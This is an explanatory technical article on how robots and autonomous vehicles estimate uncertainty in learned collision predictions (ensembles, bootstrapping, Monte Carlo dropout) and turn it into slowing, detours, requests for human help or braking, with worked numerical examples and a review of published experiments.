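# Uncertainty-Aware Collision Prediction for Mobile Robots and Vehicles in Reinforcement Learning

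## Collision predictors and the measurement of what they do not know

A collision predictor is a learned model that takes a sensor reading and a planned sequence of actions and returns the probability or expected time of a collision. Mobile robots and vehicles can use one to choose a path without first building a map. An uncertainty-aware predictor also estimates how unreliable its prediction may be due to a lack of relevant training data, and the robot moves more cautiously when this estimate is high. The idea developed within reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a machine acts, records the results, and adjusts its later choices to reduce a penalty or raise a score. In model-based reinforcement learning, the machine first fits a model that predicts the consequences of its actions and then uses that model to plan.

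A robot learning by trial and error has to collide to learn what the moments before a collision look like, but a fast collision can break it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017), from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a method designed so that robots have their early collisions at low speed and speed up only where their collision predictor has enough experience. The robot therefore needs a running measure of what its predictor has not yet learned, which an ordinary neural network does not provide.

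### Labelled windows of driving

Kahn and colleagues built training examples from logs of camera images, commands and collisions. They cut each recorded drive into windows of H time steps. Each window gives one example, consisting of the image at its first step, the H commands that followed, and a label of 1 if a collision occurred within the window and 0 otherwise. Switches on the front of their model car detected impacts. With the real quadrotor, a human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent and the algorithm counted the takeover as a collision, so some of those labels reflect the pilot's judgement rather than an actual impact.

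The network gives each window a raw score f, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts into a probability p between 0 and 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a window that ended in a collision and −log(1 − p) for one that did not. For a window that ended in a collision, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, while a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.30. Over many windows that the network cannot distinguish, the loss is lowest when p equals the fraction that ended in a collision.

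Other groups label collisions differently. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018), which deals with avoiding pedestrians, gives each episode a single label. *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor for a small flying robot on simulated flights, with a separate label for every future time step. Once the robot hits something, all the remaining steps in the sequence are also labelled as collisions. Commands issued after a crash don't change the outcome, so the group replaced them with random ones to create extra collision examples from the same flights. They added enough of these to make the numbers of examples with and without a collision nearly equal.

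Individual collision labels were still rarer than non-collision labels, so Nguyen and colleagues also gave them a higher weight in the loss. This makes the robot safer, but the output then overstates how often movements end in a collision, although it still ranks them by danger. For example, if a tenth of some group of windows end in a collision and the weight is five, the loss is lowest at p = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36, rather than at 0.1.

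### Choosing among candidate movements

Model-predictive control uses the predictor to choose actions. It plans a short way ahead, executes only the first action, and then plans again. At each time step, the controller gives the predictor the current sensor reading and each of a fixed set of short candidate movements, known as motion primitives. It scores each movement by combining the predicted risk with a task penalty, such as how far the speed falls short of the target, and picks the one with the lowest score. The robot replans with each new image, so it can correct a poor choice within a fraction of a second, provided that the next prediction is better.

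Kahn and colleagues' quadrotor compared 190 straight-line movements at various angles and speeds, and their car compared 49 curved ones, over a planning horizon of one to two seconds. Lütjens and colleagues used 11 heading angles. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) still uses this design, scoring 256 primitives at every planning step, one for each pairing of 8 vertical speeds with 32 turning rates.

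In the Berkeley system, the robot drives with its current predictor, adds the new drives to all its earlier recordings, retrains on the whole collection and repeats. It starts with little or no data, so its predictions are least trustworthy at the beginning. Planning adds another risk. The controller picks the option with the lowest of 190 predicted costs, so it tends to pick options whose costs were underestimated. It may act on a single wrongly confident "safe" prediction even if the other 189 predictions are sensible.

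### Why one network gives no warning

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Lütjens and colleagues illustrate the first with a pedestrian who may turn left or right. The robot observes her position and velocity but not her intention. If half of all pedestrians in her situation step into the robot's path, the right prediction is 0.5, and more recordings will only confirm it. This is irreducible uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The second kind, model uncertainty or epistemic uncertainty, comes from too little relevant data and would shrink with more. Suppose the pedestrian is riding a small personal vehicle that never appeared in training. The network may return 0.5 or 0.05, and either could be badly wrong, but training on recordings of such riders would correct it. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that collecting more examples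 is likely to help where model uncertainty is high, while irreducible uncertainty calls for richer measurements of each case.

A single network's probability expresses only irreducible uncertainty, as the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out. Once trained, the network gives one output for each input, and an output of 0.02 looks the same whether the training data contained ten thousand similar windows or none. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) sketch an idealised two-class problem in which a point far from all the training data receives a probability of 1.

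*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for a common type of classifier, whose units pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The Berkeley predictor has hidden units of this type. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a linear function of the input. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually stays in one region, where the top class's lead over the others keeps growing and its probability approaches 1. Rescaling the outputs afterwards, or refusing to answer below some confidence threshold, does not catch these cases. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover a robot with a camera. It explains why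 such a robot's predictor might be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, but does not prove that it will be.

A natural repair is to have the network output its own variance. Suppose that it predicts the time to collision, ŷ, together with a variance σ². The usual loss for one example with true time y, which Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, analyse in detail, is

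(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term penalizes a small variance where the error is large, and the second keeps the network from outputting a huge variance everywhere. For a given error, the sum is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. If predictions on foggy images are typically off by two seconds, the network learns to output a σ of about two seconds for fog. This is useful, but it describes only the noise in the recorded data. The loss contains no term for situations outside the recordings, so both the variance and the predicted time are extrapolations there. Kendall and Gal conclude that this kind of variance alone cannot identify inputs from outside the data, and Kahn and colleagues reject the design for the same reason.

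Measuring what a collision predictor does not know requires several models that all fit the recorded drives, so that one can see how far their predictions differ on a new image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) classifies models that predict a robot's next state by whether they capture irreducible uncertainty, model uncertainty, or both. An ordinary network captures neither, a network that outputs a variance captures irreducible uncertainty, a group of ordinary networks captures model uncertainty, and a group of variance-output networks captures both. A collision predictor already outputs a probability, so a group of collision predictors also captures both.

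### Bootstrapping and dropout

The older way to obtain alternative models is the bootstrap, a statistical method from 1979. It builds a new dataset by drawing N times at random, with replacement, from N recorded windows, so some windows appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given window is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, which for large N is close to 1/e, or 0.37, so each new dataset contains about 63 per cent of the distinct originals. A bootstrapped ensemble consists of B networks, each trained on its own resampled dataset from its own random initial weights. All B networks receive the same image and motion primitive. The mean of their outputs is the prediction, and the standard deviation is the estimate of model uncertainty.

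Where the recordings are dense, every resample contains many similar windows, so the networks converge on the same prediction. Their predictions usually scatter where there are no recordings, because each then depends on the network's particular resample and starting weights. They can still agree there, since the networks share an architecture and much of their data, so a small spread can be misleading. Resampling is also less effective on driving data. Consecutive windows from one drive overlap almost entirely, so a network that misses one window has probably trained on its neighbour. The networks' training data therefore differ less than the 37 per cent of windows each one misses would suggest.

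Resampling may not be the main source of disagreement between the networks in a bootstrapped ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every network on the full dataset, varied only the starting weights and the order of the examples, and reported that resampling made their results worse. Jain and Bates later split this disagreement into a part from resampling and a part from randomness in training, and found that the second part was larger on the classification tasks they studied. Del Col and colleagues likewise train three networks that differ only in such random choices. They average the three outputs, which steadies the prediction, but the average alone does not show how much the outputs differed.

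Several networks take several times the memory and computation of one. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) describes a method that needs less of both: one shared network with several output branches, each trained on its own resample of the data.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout reduces overfitting by setting a random selection of units to zero on each training pass, so that no unit relies too much on particular others. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same input through the network T times, with a new random selection of units set to zero each time, and take the mean and variance of the T outputs. This works with any network already trained with dropout, without retraining. Nguyen and colleagues save further time by applying Monte Carlo dropout only to the part of their network that processes the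 depth image.

Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages the network's predictions over all settings of its weights in proportion to how plausible each setting is given the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues find it more plausible to treat dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights, at least when the designer sets the dropout rate by hand. They argue that any sensible estimate of the uncertainty the data leave must depend on the data, which a hand-set rate does not.

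Kahn and colleagues combine multiple networks with dropout because each method has a weakness. A robot has time to run only a few networks per decision, and a spread computed from a few values is inaccurate. Dropout takes little computation but tends to underestimate the uncertainty. In simulation they ran 50 networks and dropped 20 per cent of the units. On the real robots they could run only 5 networks, and dropped 5 per cent. Lütjens and colleagues drop 30 per cent. Their paper gives p as 0.7 because it defines p as the probability of keeping a unit, whereas Kahn and colleagues define it as the probability of dropping one.

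The combined procedure in the pedestrian work runs as follows:

1. Draw five resampled datasets from the recorded experience and train one network on each, with dropout on.
2. At each time step, take the current observation and one motion primitive, and run them through the first network 20 times, with a new random set of silenced units each time.
3. Do the same with the other four networks, which makes 100 predicted collision probabilities for that primitive.
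4. Compute the mean and the variance of the 100, and repeat for the remaining primitives.

Drawing the hundred samples takes 32 milliseconds on average, but the samples are not independent. Their total variance is the variance among the five network averages plus the average variance within each network, and the first term is computed from only five values, however many dropout passes are added.

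### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A robot evaluates driving straight ahead for two seconds, once towards a kind of pillar it has passed hundreds of times and once towards a glass door, a kind of obstacle absent from its training data. Each entry is one network's average over its 20 dropout passes.

| Input | Net 1 | Net 2 | Net 3 | Net 4 | Net 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
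| Pillar | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Glass door | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.294 |

For the pillar, the deviations from the mean are −0.02, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and 0.02. Their squares average 0.0002, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.014. The same steps for the door give 0.294, about twenty times as much. A planner that used only the mean would treat the two movements as equally risky. The dropout passes add a little to the spread. If the 20 outputs of each network have a standard deviation of 0.02 for the pillar and 0.05 for the door, the standard deviation over all 100 predictions is 0.024 for the pillar and 0.298 for the door.

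Measured uncertainty also depends on whether the spread is calculated before or after the logistic function. Suppose a third image, full of glare, produces the raw scores −12, −10, −8, −6 and −4. The networks disagree strongly, with a standard deviation of 2.8, but the logistic function compresses their scores into probabilities between 0.000006 and 0.018, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The glare image therefore looks half as uncertain as the familiar pillar when measured by probabilities, but about forty times more uncertain when measured by raw scores, where the pillar's spread is about 0.07. Kahn and colleagues use the spread of the raw scores for this reason. Lütjens and colleagues use the spread of the probabilities, so their measure can miss strong disagreement among networks that all predict a risk near zero.

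## Formulas that turn disagreement into a lower speed, a detour or a stop

A robot that has a mean prediction and a spread for each candidate movement needs a rule for acting on them. Researchers have combined the two numbers in several ways, and the formula determines whether an uncertain robot slows down, steers elsewhere, asks a person to take over or brakes. The formulas below, and the settings credited to a named group, come from published papers. The derivations and all other figures are illustrative and do not appear in those papers.

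### Slowing as the estimated risk rises

Kahn and colleagues replace the predicted collision probability with a more pessimistic figure:

P = L(m + k·s)

Here m is the mean of the raw scores from all the networks and dropout passes, s is their standard deviation, and L is the logistic function. The designer chooses the uncertainty weight k, which must be zero or more. With k = 0 the formula ignores disagreement, and with k = 2 it calculates the risk from a score two standard deviations above the mean. At most a quarter of the scores can lie further than that from the mean, whatever their distribution, so P is a cautious summary of the networks' predictions. The real risk can still be higher than P, because the networks can all be wrong together.

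Each candidate movement then receives the cost

C = C_task + λ·P·v²

where C_task is the penalty for departing from the task, v is the robot's speed at the end of the movement, and λ is the collision weight, which fixes how much collisions matter relative to the task. Kinetic energy also grows with the square of speed, so the last term roughly follows how hard the robot would hit.

The formula adds the spread to the raw score before the logistic function can compress it. For the earlier glare image, whose raw scores have a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 2.83, k = 2 gives a pessimistic probability of L(−2.34), or 0.088. Adding twice the spread of the probabilities to their mean would instead give 0.004 + 2 × 0.007, or 0.018, about a fifth as much. This sum could also exceed 1, whereas L always returns a value between 0 and 1.

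Nothing in these formulas orders the robot to slow down. The slowdown comes from the planner's search for the cheapest movement, and a short derivation shows how large it is. The real quadrotor's task was to fly forward at a target speed v\*. Kahn and colleagues say only that they encoded this as an "ℓ2 norm", which could mean the distance from the target or its square. Assume the square, and hold P fixed while the speed varies. Flying straight ahead at speed v then costs

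C = (v − v\*)² + λPv²

The slope of this cost is 2(v − v\*) + 2λPv. Setting the slope to zero gives the cheapest speed:

v = v\*/(1 + λP)

The table below uses the quadrotor's target speed of 1.6 m/s and its uncertainty weight of 2. The collision weight of 10 and the mean score of −3 are invented. The last column shows the speed with the lowest total penalty when the task penalty is the absolute difference from the target speed. This speed is 1/(2λP), or the target speed if that is lower.

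| Spread s | Risk estimate P | Speed, squared penalty (m/s) | Speed, plain distance (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.069 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

When the networks disagree strongly, the squared-penalty robot slows from 1.09 to 0.19 m/s, as intended, although the mean prediction has not changed. The row for a spread of 0.2 shows the weakness. If there is a wall ahead and all the networks wrongly agree on a score near −3, the robot slows by only 13 per cent and hits the wall at 0.95 m/s, with about 24 times the kinetic energy it would have at 0.19 m/s. Under the plain-distance reading, the robot slows by about 31 per cent but still moves ten times as fast as it would with a spread of 2.

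A very low mean can also cancel a large spread. When the networks' average prediction of free space is more confident, they must disagree more to slow the robot. P reaches 0.5 when m + k·s = 0, so with k = 2, a mean of −3 requires a spread of 1.5 and a mean of −8 requires a spread of 4.

The derivation simplifies the real controller by treating P as independent of speed. P usually rises with speed because a faster movement covers more ground within the quadrotor's 1.5-second planning horizon, so the planner would settle on a lower speed than the formula gives. The planner also chooses from a fixed list of speeds rather than a continuous range.

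That list contains movements at different angles, so the same cost can produce a detour. Suppose that the task penalty is the squared difference between the robot's velocity and a velocity of v\* straight ahead. For a movement at angle φ to that direction, the cheapest speed is v\*·cos φ/(1 + λP) and the cost at that speed is

v\*²·[1 − cos²φ/(1 + λP)]

The planner therefore chooses the direction with the largest cos²φ/(1 + λP). With the numbers from the table, flying straight at the disputed object (spread 2) gives 0.12. A familiar opening 45 degrees off course, with the same mean score and no spread, gives 0.34, so the robot turns and flies through it at 0.77 m/s. It would turn towards any such opening up to about 65 degrees off course. If the spread straight ahead were 0.2, the limit would be about 21 degrees. Kahn and colleagues gave their model car a target speed but no target direction,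 so turning carries no penalty, and the car should turn whenever another direction has a lower risk at the same speed.

The formula never stops the robot, because P cannot exceed 1 and the speed therefore never falls below v\*/(1 + λ), or 0.15 m/s in the example. Kahn and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method needs no separate safety controller. Earlier systems predicted failures and then switched to a hand-designed manoeuvre, which had to be able to rescue the robot from any unsafe situation. Moving slowly avoids that requirement as long as a slow collision is harmless, as it is when a small quadrotor approaches a fixed obstacle but not when the obstacle is an oncoming car.

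### Steering away from disputed directions

Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of their formula for that reason. Stopping or slowing is not always safe, they argue, and they give the examples of a highway and of other agents that behave adversarially. Their robot has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian, and its controller picks the motion primitive with the lowest value of

C = λ_v·Var(p) + λ_c·E(p) + λ_g·t

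E(p) and Var(p) are the mean and variance of the 100 predicted collision probabilities. The controller estimates t, the time to goal in seconds, from the straight-line distance between the end of the primitive and the goal. The weights after training are λ_v = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2. The candidate movements differ in heading, so the robot responds to uncertainty by turning.

One unit of cost is therefore equivalent to half a second of travel. A collision that is certain has a cost of 25, so the robot will accept up to 12.5 seconds of extra travel to avoid it. How much extra travel it will accept to avoid disagreement depends on how large the variance of a probability can be.

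Every prediction p lies between 0 and 1, so p² is never larger than p, and the mean of p² is never larger than the mean of p. Write μ for that mean. The variance is the mean of p² minus μ², so

Var(p) ≤ μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ) ≤ 0.25

The last step holds because μ(1 − μ) is largest at μ = 0.5. The variance reaches 0.25 only when half the predictions are exactly 0 and half are exactly 1. The penalty for this split is 200 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.5 = 62.5. The next table applies the published weights to this and other cases, including the earlier pillar, glass door and glare image examples. The final column gives the extra travel time the robot would accept to choose a movement with no predicted risk.

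| Predictions | Mean | Variance | Cost of variance | Cost of mean | Total | Extra travel (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All predict a certain collision | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Half predict 1, half predict 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 31 |
| One in five predicts 1, the rest 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 18.5 |
| Glass door | 0.30 | 0.089 | 17.8 | 7.5 | 25.3 | 12.6 |
| Pillar | 0.30 | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
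| Glare image | 0.004 | 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Because of the variance term, the robot would take a detour almost nine seconds longer to avoid the glass door than to avoid the pillar.

The same term ranks some movements in an order that nobody would choose. If every heading is either certain to hit something or in dispute, a robot with these weights prefers the certain collision to the evenly split vote, unless the disputed heading is more than 18.75 seconds faster. The problem does not require an even split. When all predictions are 0 or 1, the disputed movement costs more than the certain collision if

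200μ(1 − μ) + 25μ > 25

which simplifies to (1 − μ)(200μ − 25) > 0. This is true for every μ between one-eighth and 1. One network in five that predicts a collision, against four that predict none, is enough. The variance penalizes disagreement in both directions, including the possibility that the movement is safer than the mean suggests. Kahn and colleagues' formula largely avoids this, because P cannot exceed 1 and a disputed movement therefore never costs noticeably more than a certain collision at the same speed.

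This matters more often when the robot has people on every side, because there may be no heading that all the networks rate as free. When there is only one pedestrian in front of it, the robot usually has such a heading, which beats both bad options.

The bound also keeps the variance term small when the networks on average rate a movement as safe. If the average predicted probability is 0.01, the variance cannot exceed 0.0099, and the term cannot add more than about 2 to the cost, or one second of travel. The glare image in the table is an extreme case.

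Leaving out speed also removes a way to respond when every heading is unfamiliar. If fog raises the variance by the same amount for all 11 headings, the planner's comparison between them doesn't change, and the robot carries on as before. Kahn and colleagues' robot would slow down in the same fog.

Lütjens and colleagues intend their rule to keep the robot away from uncertain regions early enough that an underlying safety controller rarely has to intervene. They object to systems in which a novelty detector switches control to a safety controller once the detector's output crosses a threshold, because the switch is often abrupt and makes the vehicle's driving uncomfortable and hard to predict.

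The group also changes the sign of the variance weight, λ_v, during training. A robot that always avoids disagreement explores little and may never find a good route, so λ_v starts at −50,000 and rises linearly to 200. At the start, an evenly split vote lowers a movement's penalty by 12,500, while a certain collision raises it by only 25. The weight stays negative for 99.6 per cent of the increase, and the robot seeks out disagreement throughout that time. This is reasonable in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, but Kahn and colleagues wanted their robots to learn in the real world, so they needed caution from the first run.

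### Asking a person to take over

McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, use disagreement to decide when a small indoor car may no longer drive alone. Their collision predictor gives a time to collision. From 100 random samples of its prediction they compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, both in seconds, and the car requests human help when

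μ − β·σ < 2

The multiplier β is the uncertainty weight. If μ is 5 seconds and β is 2, the car continues when the spread is 1 second, because 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, which is above the 2-second threshold. It asks for help when the spread is 2 seconds, because 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. The decision changes at a spread of 1.5 seconds, where 5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2. If the mean is below 2 seconds, the car asks for help whatever the spread.

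McAllister and colleagues test several values of β and record, for each, the share of impending crashes the car avoids and how much of the time it drives without help. A larger β leads to more requests for help and fewer crashes. They do not recommend one value, and the choice for a system in real use depends on how much human attention is available and how bad a crash would be.

They also test a version without the spread, for a single network that gives only one predicted time. It requests help when μ − β < 2, where β is a fixed margin in seconds. Suppose a crash is 1.5 seconds away, but the samples average 5 seconds with a spread of only 0.1. The version with the spread misses the crash unless β is above 30. The fixed-margin version catches it with any margin above 3 seconds, but the car then also requests help whenever the predicted time is 5 seconds or less, in familiar corridors as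 well as new ones. The spread is worth computing only if it is higher before the crashes that the mean misses than in ordinary driving, which can be checked on the recorded drives.

Under McAllister and colleagues' rule, an unfamiliar image leads to a request for help only if it shortens the predicted time or makes the predictions of that time vary. They argue that triggering requests with a novelty detector that ignores collisions would make the robot too cautious. For example, a car that learned to drive under white ceilings would ask for help under black ones, although the colour of the ceiling doesn't affect whether it will hit a wall.

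The tests assume that human help always prevents the collision. This makes predictors easier to compare, but it ignores the time a person needs to notice the request, understand the situation and act. If a collision is correctly predicted two seconds ahead and the operator takes a second and a half to respond, only half a second remains. The assumption also makes unnecessary requests look harmless, although people may respond more slowly after receiving many of them.

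### Ruling out individual actions

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) applies disagreement between networks to a simulated truck on a highway. Each network estimates the value of an action rather than predicting collisions directly. The value is the total reward the truck can expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. The truck earns up to 1 point per second for driving fast and loses 10 points for a collision, so a low value can mean either danger or slow traffic.

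The ten networks in the ensemble differ by more than their data and starting weights. Hoel and colleagues add to each one a second network with random weights that never change, so that network k gives the value

Q_k = f_k + b·p_k

where f_k is the part that learns, p_k is the fixed random part and b is a scale factor. Suppose that the recordings show an action to be worth 50. If the random part contributes 3 in one network and −4 in another, the learning parts settle at 47 and 54, and both totals come to 50. In a situation without recordings nothing has taught the learning parts to cancel the random ones, so the totals tend to differ. This should make disagreement outside the training distribution more dependable than in a plain ensemble, but it also means that the size of the disagreement depends partly on b. In a later paper the same three researchers warn that too small a factor leaves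 unfamiliar situations looking certain, and that too large a one makes it hard for the learning part to adapt.

For every action the controller computes the ratio

c = (standard deviation of the Q_k) / (mean of the Q_k)

and rules out actions for which c exceeds a threshold. It takes the remaining action with the highest mean value. If none remains, the truck carries out a fallback action: it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s². Because the controller judges each action separately, it can reject a lane change and still choose gentle braking, for instance, before it resorts to the fallback.

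Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02 after the ratio for chosen actions settled at about 0.01 in ordinary test traffic. An action above the threshold is therefore clearly more uncertain than usual, but the threshold does not correspond to any particular probability of a collision.

Dividing by the mean makes the ratio independent of the units of reward but dependent on where zero lies on the value scale. On the highway, a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of 0.0125 when the mean value is 80, and the controller allows the action. When the mean is 40, the ratio is 0.025 and the controller forbids the action, although the networks disagree by the same amount. Being stuck behind slow traffic could be enough to halve the truck's mean value. For a fixed standard deviation, the ratio grows without limit as the mean approaches zero. A standard deviation of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.1 at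 a mean of 1 and 10 at a mean of 0.01.

Some of this extra caution is useful, since an action may have a low mean value because the networks predict a collision. However, when the mean is negative, the ratio is too. A standard deviation of 0.1 with a mean of −0.5 gives −0.2, which is below any positive threshold. Applied literally, the rule would allow an action with a negative expected value instead of triggering the fallback. Using the absolute value of the mean prevents this, but the published definition does not include it.

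A companion paper shows how much the threshold depends on the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) use the same rule with a reward of 1 for crossing an intersection and −1 for a collision. The ratio in ordinary traffic there averages about 0.04, with one value in a hundred above 0.15. They set the threshold at 0.2, ten times the highway figure. At the highest possible value in each setting, however, both thresholds allow a standard deviation equal to a fifth of the collision penalty. On the highway, each second's reward counts 0.99 times as much as that of the second before, so the highest value is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, and the rule allows a standard deviation of 2. At the intersection, the highest value is about 1 and the rule allows 0.2.

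Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, drop the ratio and limit the variance of the values directly, which removes the problem near zero. The limit still depends on the size of the rewards, as they point out, so doubling all the rewards requires doubling the allowed standard deviation. The newer rule also checks only the action with the highest mean value. If that action exceeds the limit, the truck switches to its backup plan without considering the second-best action. A separate limit covers irreducible uncertainty, such as the chance that a car will emerge from behind a building. Designers can adjust both limits after training.

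The backup plan shows why stopping is hard to use as a response to every warning. Hoel and colleagues have the truck stop only if it can do so before the intersection while braking at no more than 3 m/s². Otherwise the truck takes the action its networks selected, even though the rule has just classed that action as too uncertain. A truck that always braked could stop in the path of crossing traffic and cause more collisions. At 15 m/s the truck needs 15²/(2 × 3), or 37.5 metres, to stop, so a warning that comes any closer to the intersection doesn't change what it does.

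The highway fallback has a similar cost. From 25 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² takes just over six seconds and 78 metres, while cars behind may be travelling at up to 35 m/s. Hoel and colleagues describe their fallback as simple and suggest that a more advanced safety function could use a graded confidence figure,

1 − (c − c_min)/(c_safe − c_min)

where c_safe is the threshold and c_min is the lowest ratio the designer expects. With c_min = 0.01 and c_safe = 0.02, a ratio of 0.015 gives a confidence of 0.5, and anything above 0.02 gives a negative number. A truck could then ease off at 0.5 and keep hard braking for values below zero. The group expects that a real vehicle would still need a safety layer beneath the learned controller.

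### When the spread itself is wrong

Kahn and colleagues say that their approach depends strongly on accurate uncertainty estimates. A robot that underestimates its uncertainty may crash catastrophically, while one that overestimates it remains permanently overcautious. The same errors lead to different behaviour under the other rules.

| Rule | Spread far too high | Spread far too low |
|---|---|---|
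| Kahn and colleagues | The robot creeps or takes a familiar detour | It drives almost as fast as in a familiar place |
| Lütjens and colleagues | It makes long detours around harmless areas, but does not react if the error is the same for every heading | It chooses by mean risk and time to goal |
| McAllister and colleagues | It asks for help that it does not need | It drives on without help |
| Hoel and colleagues | It brakes hard in ordinary traffic | It takes the action with the highest mean value |

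Overestimating uncertainty does the least lasting harm when a robot keeps moving and learning. A quadrotor that slows to a creep still records images and collisions, and retraining on them should reduce the disagreement. This correction fails if a familiar detour always scores better than the uncertain route, because the robot then never visits the uncertain place. If a truck brakes unnecessarily on a highway, later retraining can't undo the mistake, which also endangers the vehicles behind it.

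Thresholds make small errors matter more. On the highway, a ratio of 0.019 allows an action and 0.021 forbids it, so a slight error in the spread can decide between overtaking and hard braking. In the formulas of Kahn and colleagues and of Lütjens and colleagues, a slight error changes a movement's score only slightly, and the robot usually still chooses the same movement. But no level of disagreement forces the robot to react under these two formulas, because a high enough task penalty can outweigh it.

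An underestimate of the uncertainty leaves each rule relying mainly on the mean prediction, which comes from the same networks whose agreement was misleading. Raising the uncertainty weight helps little when the spread is nearly zero. In the quadrotor example, the weight would have to be 20 instead of 2 to slow the robot to 0.19 m/s for the confident error with a spread of 0.2. That weight would also slow the robot from 1.04 to 0.60 m/s in a thoroughly familiar scene with the same mean score and a spread of 0.07.

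## Training runs on quadrotors and a model car

The slowdown formula helps only if the networks' predictions differ before collisions, which has to be tested by experiment. Kahn and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated quadrotor, a real quadrotor and a model car. In each case they trained robots with and without the uncertainty term, then compared how fast the robots were moving when they crashed during training and how close they came to their target speed. They report most results as plots, so few exact figures are available.

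### One cylinder in simulation

The simulated quadrotor had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a single cylinder of radius 0.2 metres. Its visual input was a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels. Its predictor covered the next 1.2 seconds, or 0.6 metres of flight at the target speed.

Each training run had 20 rounds of 20 flights, with retraining after each round. Kahn and colleagues ran every setting five times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a computer's random choices), for a total of 2,000 flights per setting.

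With the uncertainty weight at zero, the quadrotor ended up flying at close to 0.5 m/s, but it hit the cylinder at high speed while learning. Higher weights led to fewer and slower crashes but also slowed learning. Kahn and colleagues present the weight as a way to trade risk during training against the time needed to learn the task, but they also report in the appendix that with large weights, the quadrotor never reached the target speed within the 20 rounds.

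The group counted crashes per training run rather than per metre flown, so some of the drop in crashes could be because slower robots cover less distance and meet the obstacle less often. Crash speed is a better measure, but a robot that always moved slowly would do well on that too.

### Controls for plain caution

To test whether general slowness explained the result, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a fixed number c. The risk estimate became L(m + c), so every prediction got the same penalty. Values of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and left the quadrotor further from its target speed. A value of 100 made training much safer but the quadrotor much slower. The researchers conclude that the uncertainty term reflects something about the robot's surroundings and does more than discourage speed.

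The logistic function may explain much of this pattern. The table applies the constants to three invented raw scores: −6 for open space, 2 for a cylinder that the networks recognise, and −15 for a cylinder that they misclassify with high confidence as open space.

| Constant c | Open space | Recognised cylinder | Mistaken cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.89 | 0.0000003 |
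| 1 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.0000008 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Here, a constant of 10 makes open space look nearly as dangerous as the recognised cylinder, so the robot slows down where it is safe, yet it hardly affects the prediction that is about to cause a crash. With a constant of 100, every direction has a risk of 1, so the camera image no longer influences the choice of movement.

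Kahn and colleagues did not publish the networks' raw scores, but their results hint at how low some were. A constant of 100 slowed the robot enough to make it safer, yet for any score well above −10, a constant of 10 would have produced nearly the same risk estimate as 100. In the fast crashes that remained with a constant of 10, the networks therefore probably gave scores below −10, which correspond to predicted collision probabilities under 0.00005. The spread is supposed to expose such confident errors.

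The control rules out uniform pessimism in the raw score as the source of the benefit. But it is a rather weak comparison, because the group tried no values between 10 and 100, and a large constant blurs the difference between obstacles and open space. A lower target speed would not have that effect.

A stronger baseline would be a preset schedule that kept the quadrotor slow in the first rounds and let it fly faster in each later one. The spread should shrink as recordings accumulate, so such a schedule could reproduce its average effect on speed without using the images. Kahn and colleagues did not test one, so their robots may have benefited from being cautious early on rather than in the right places.

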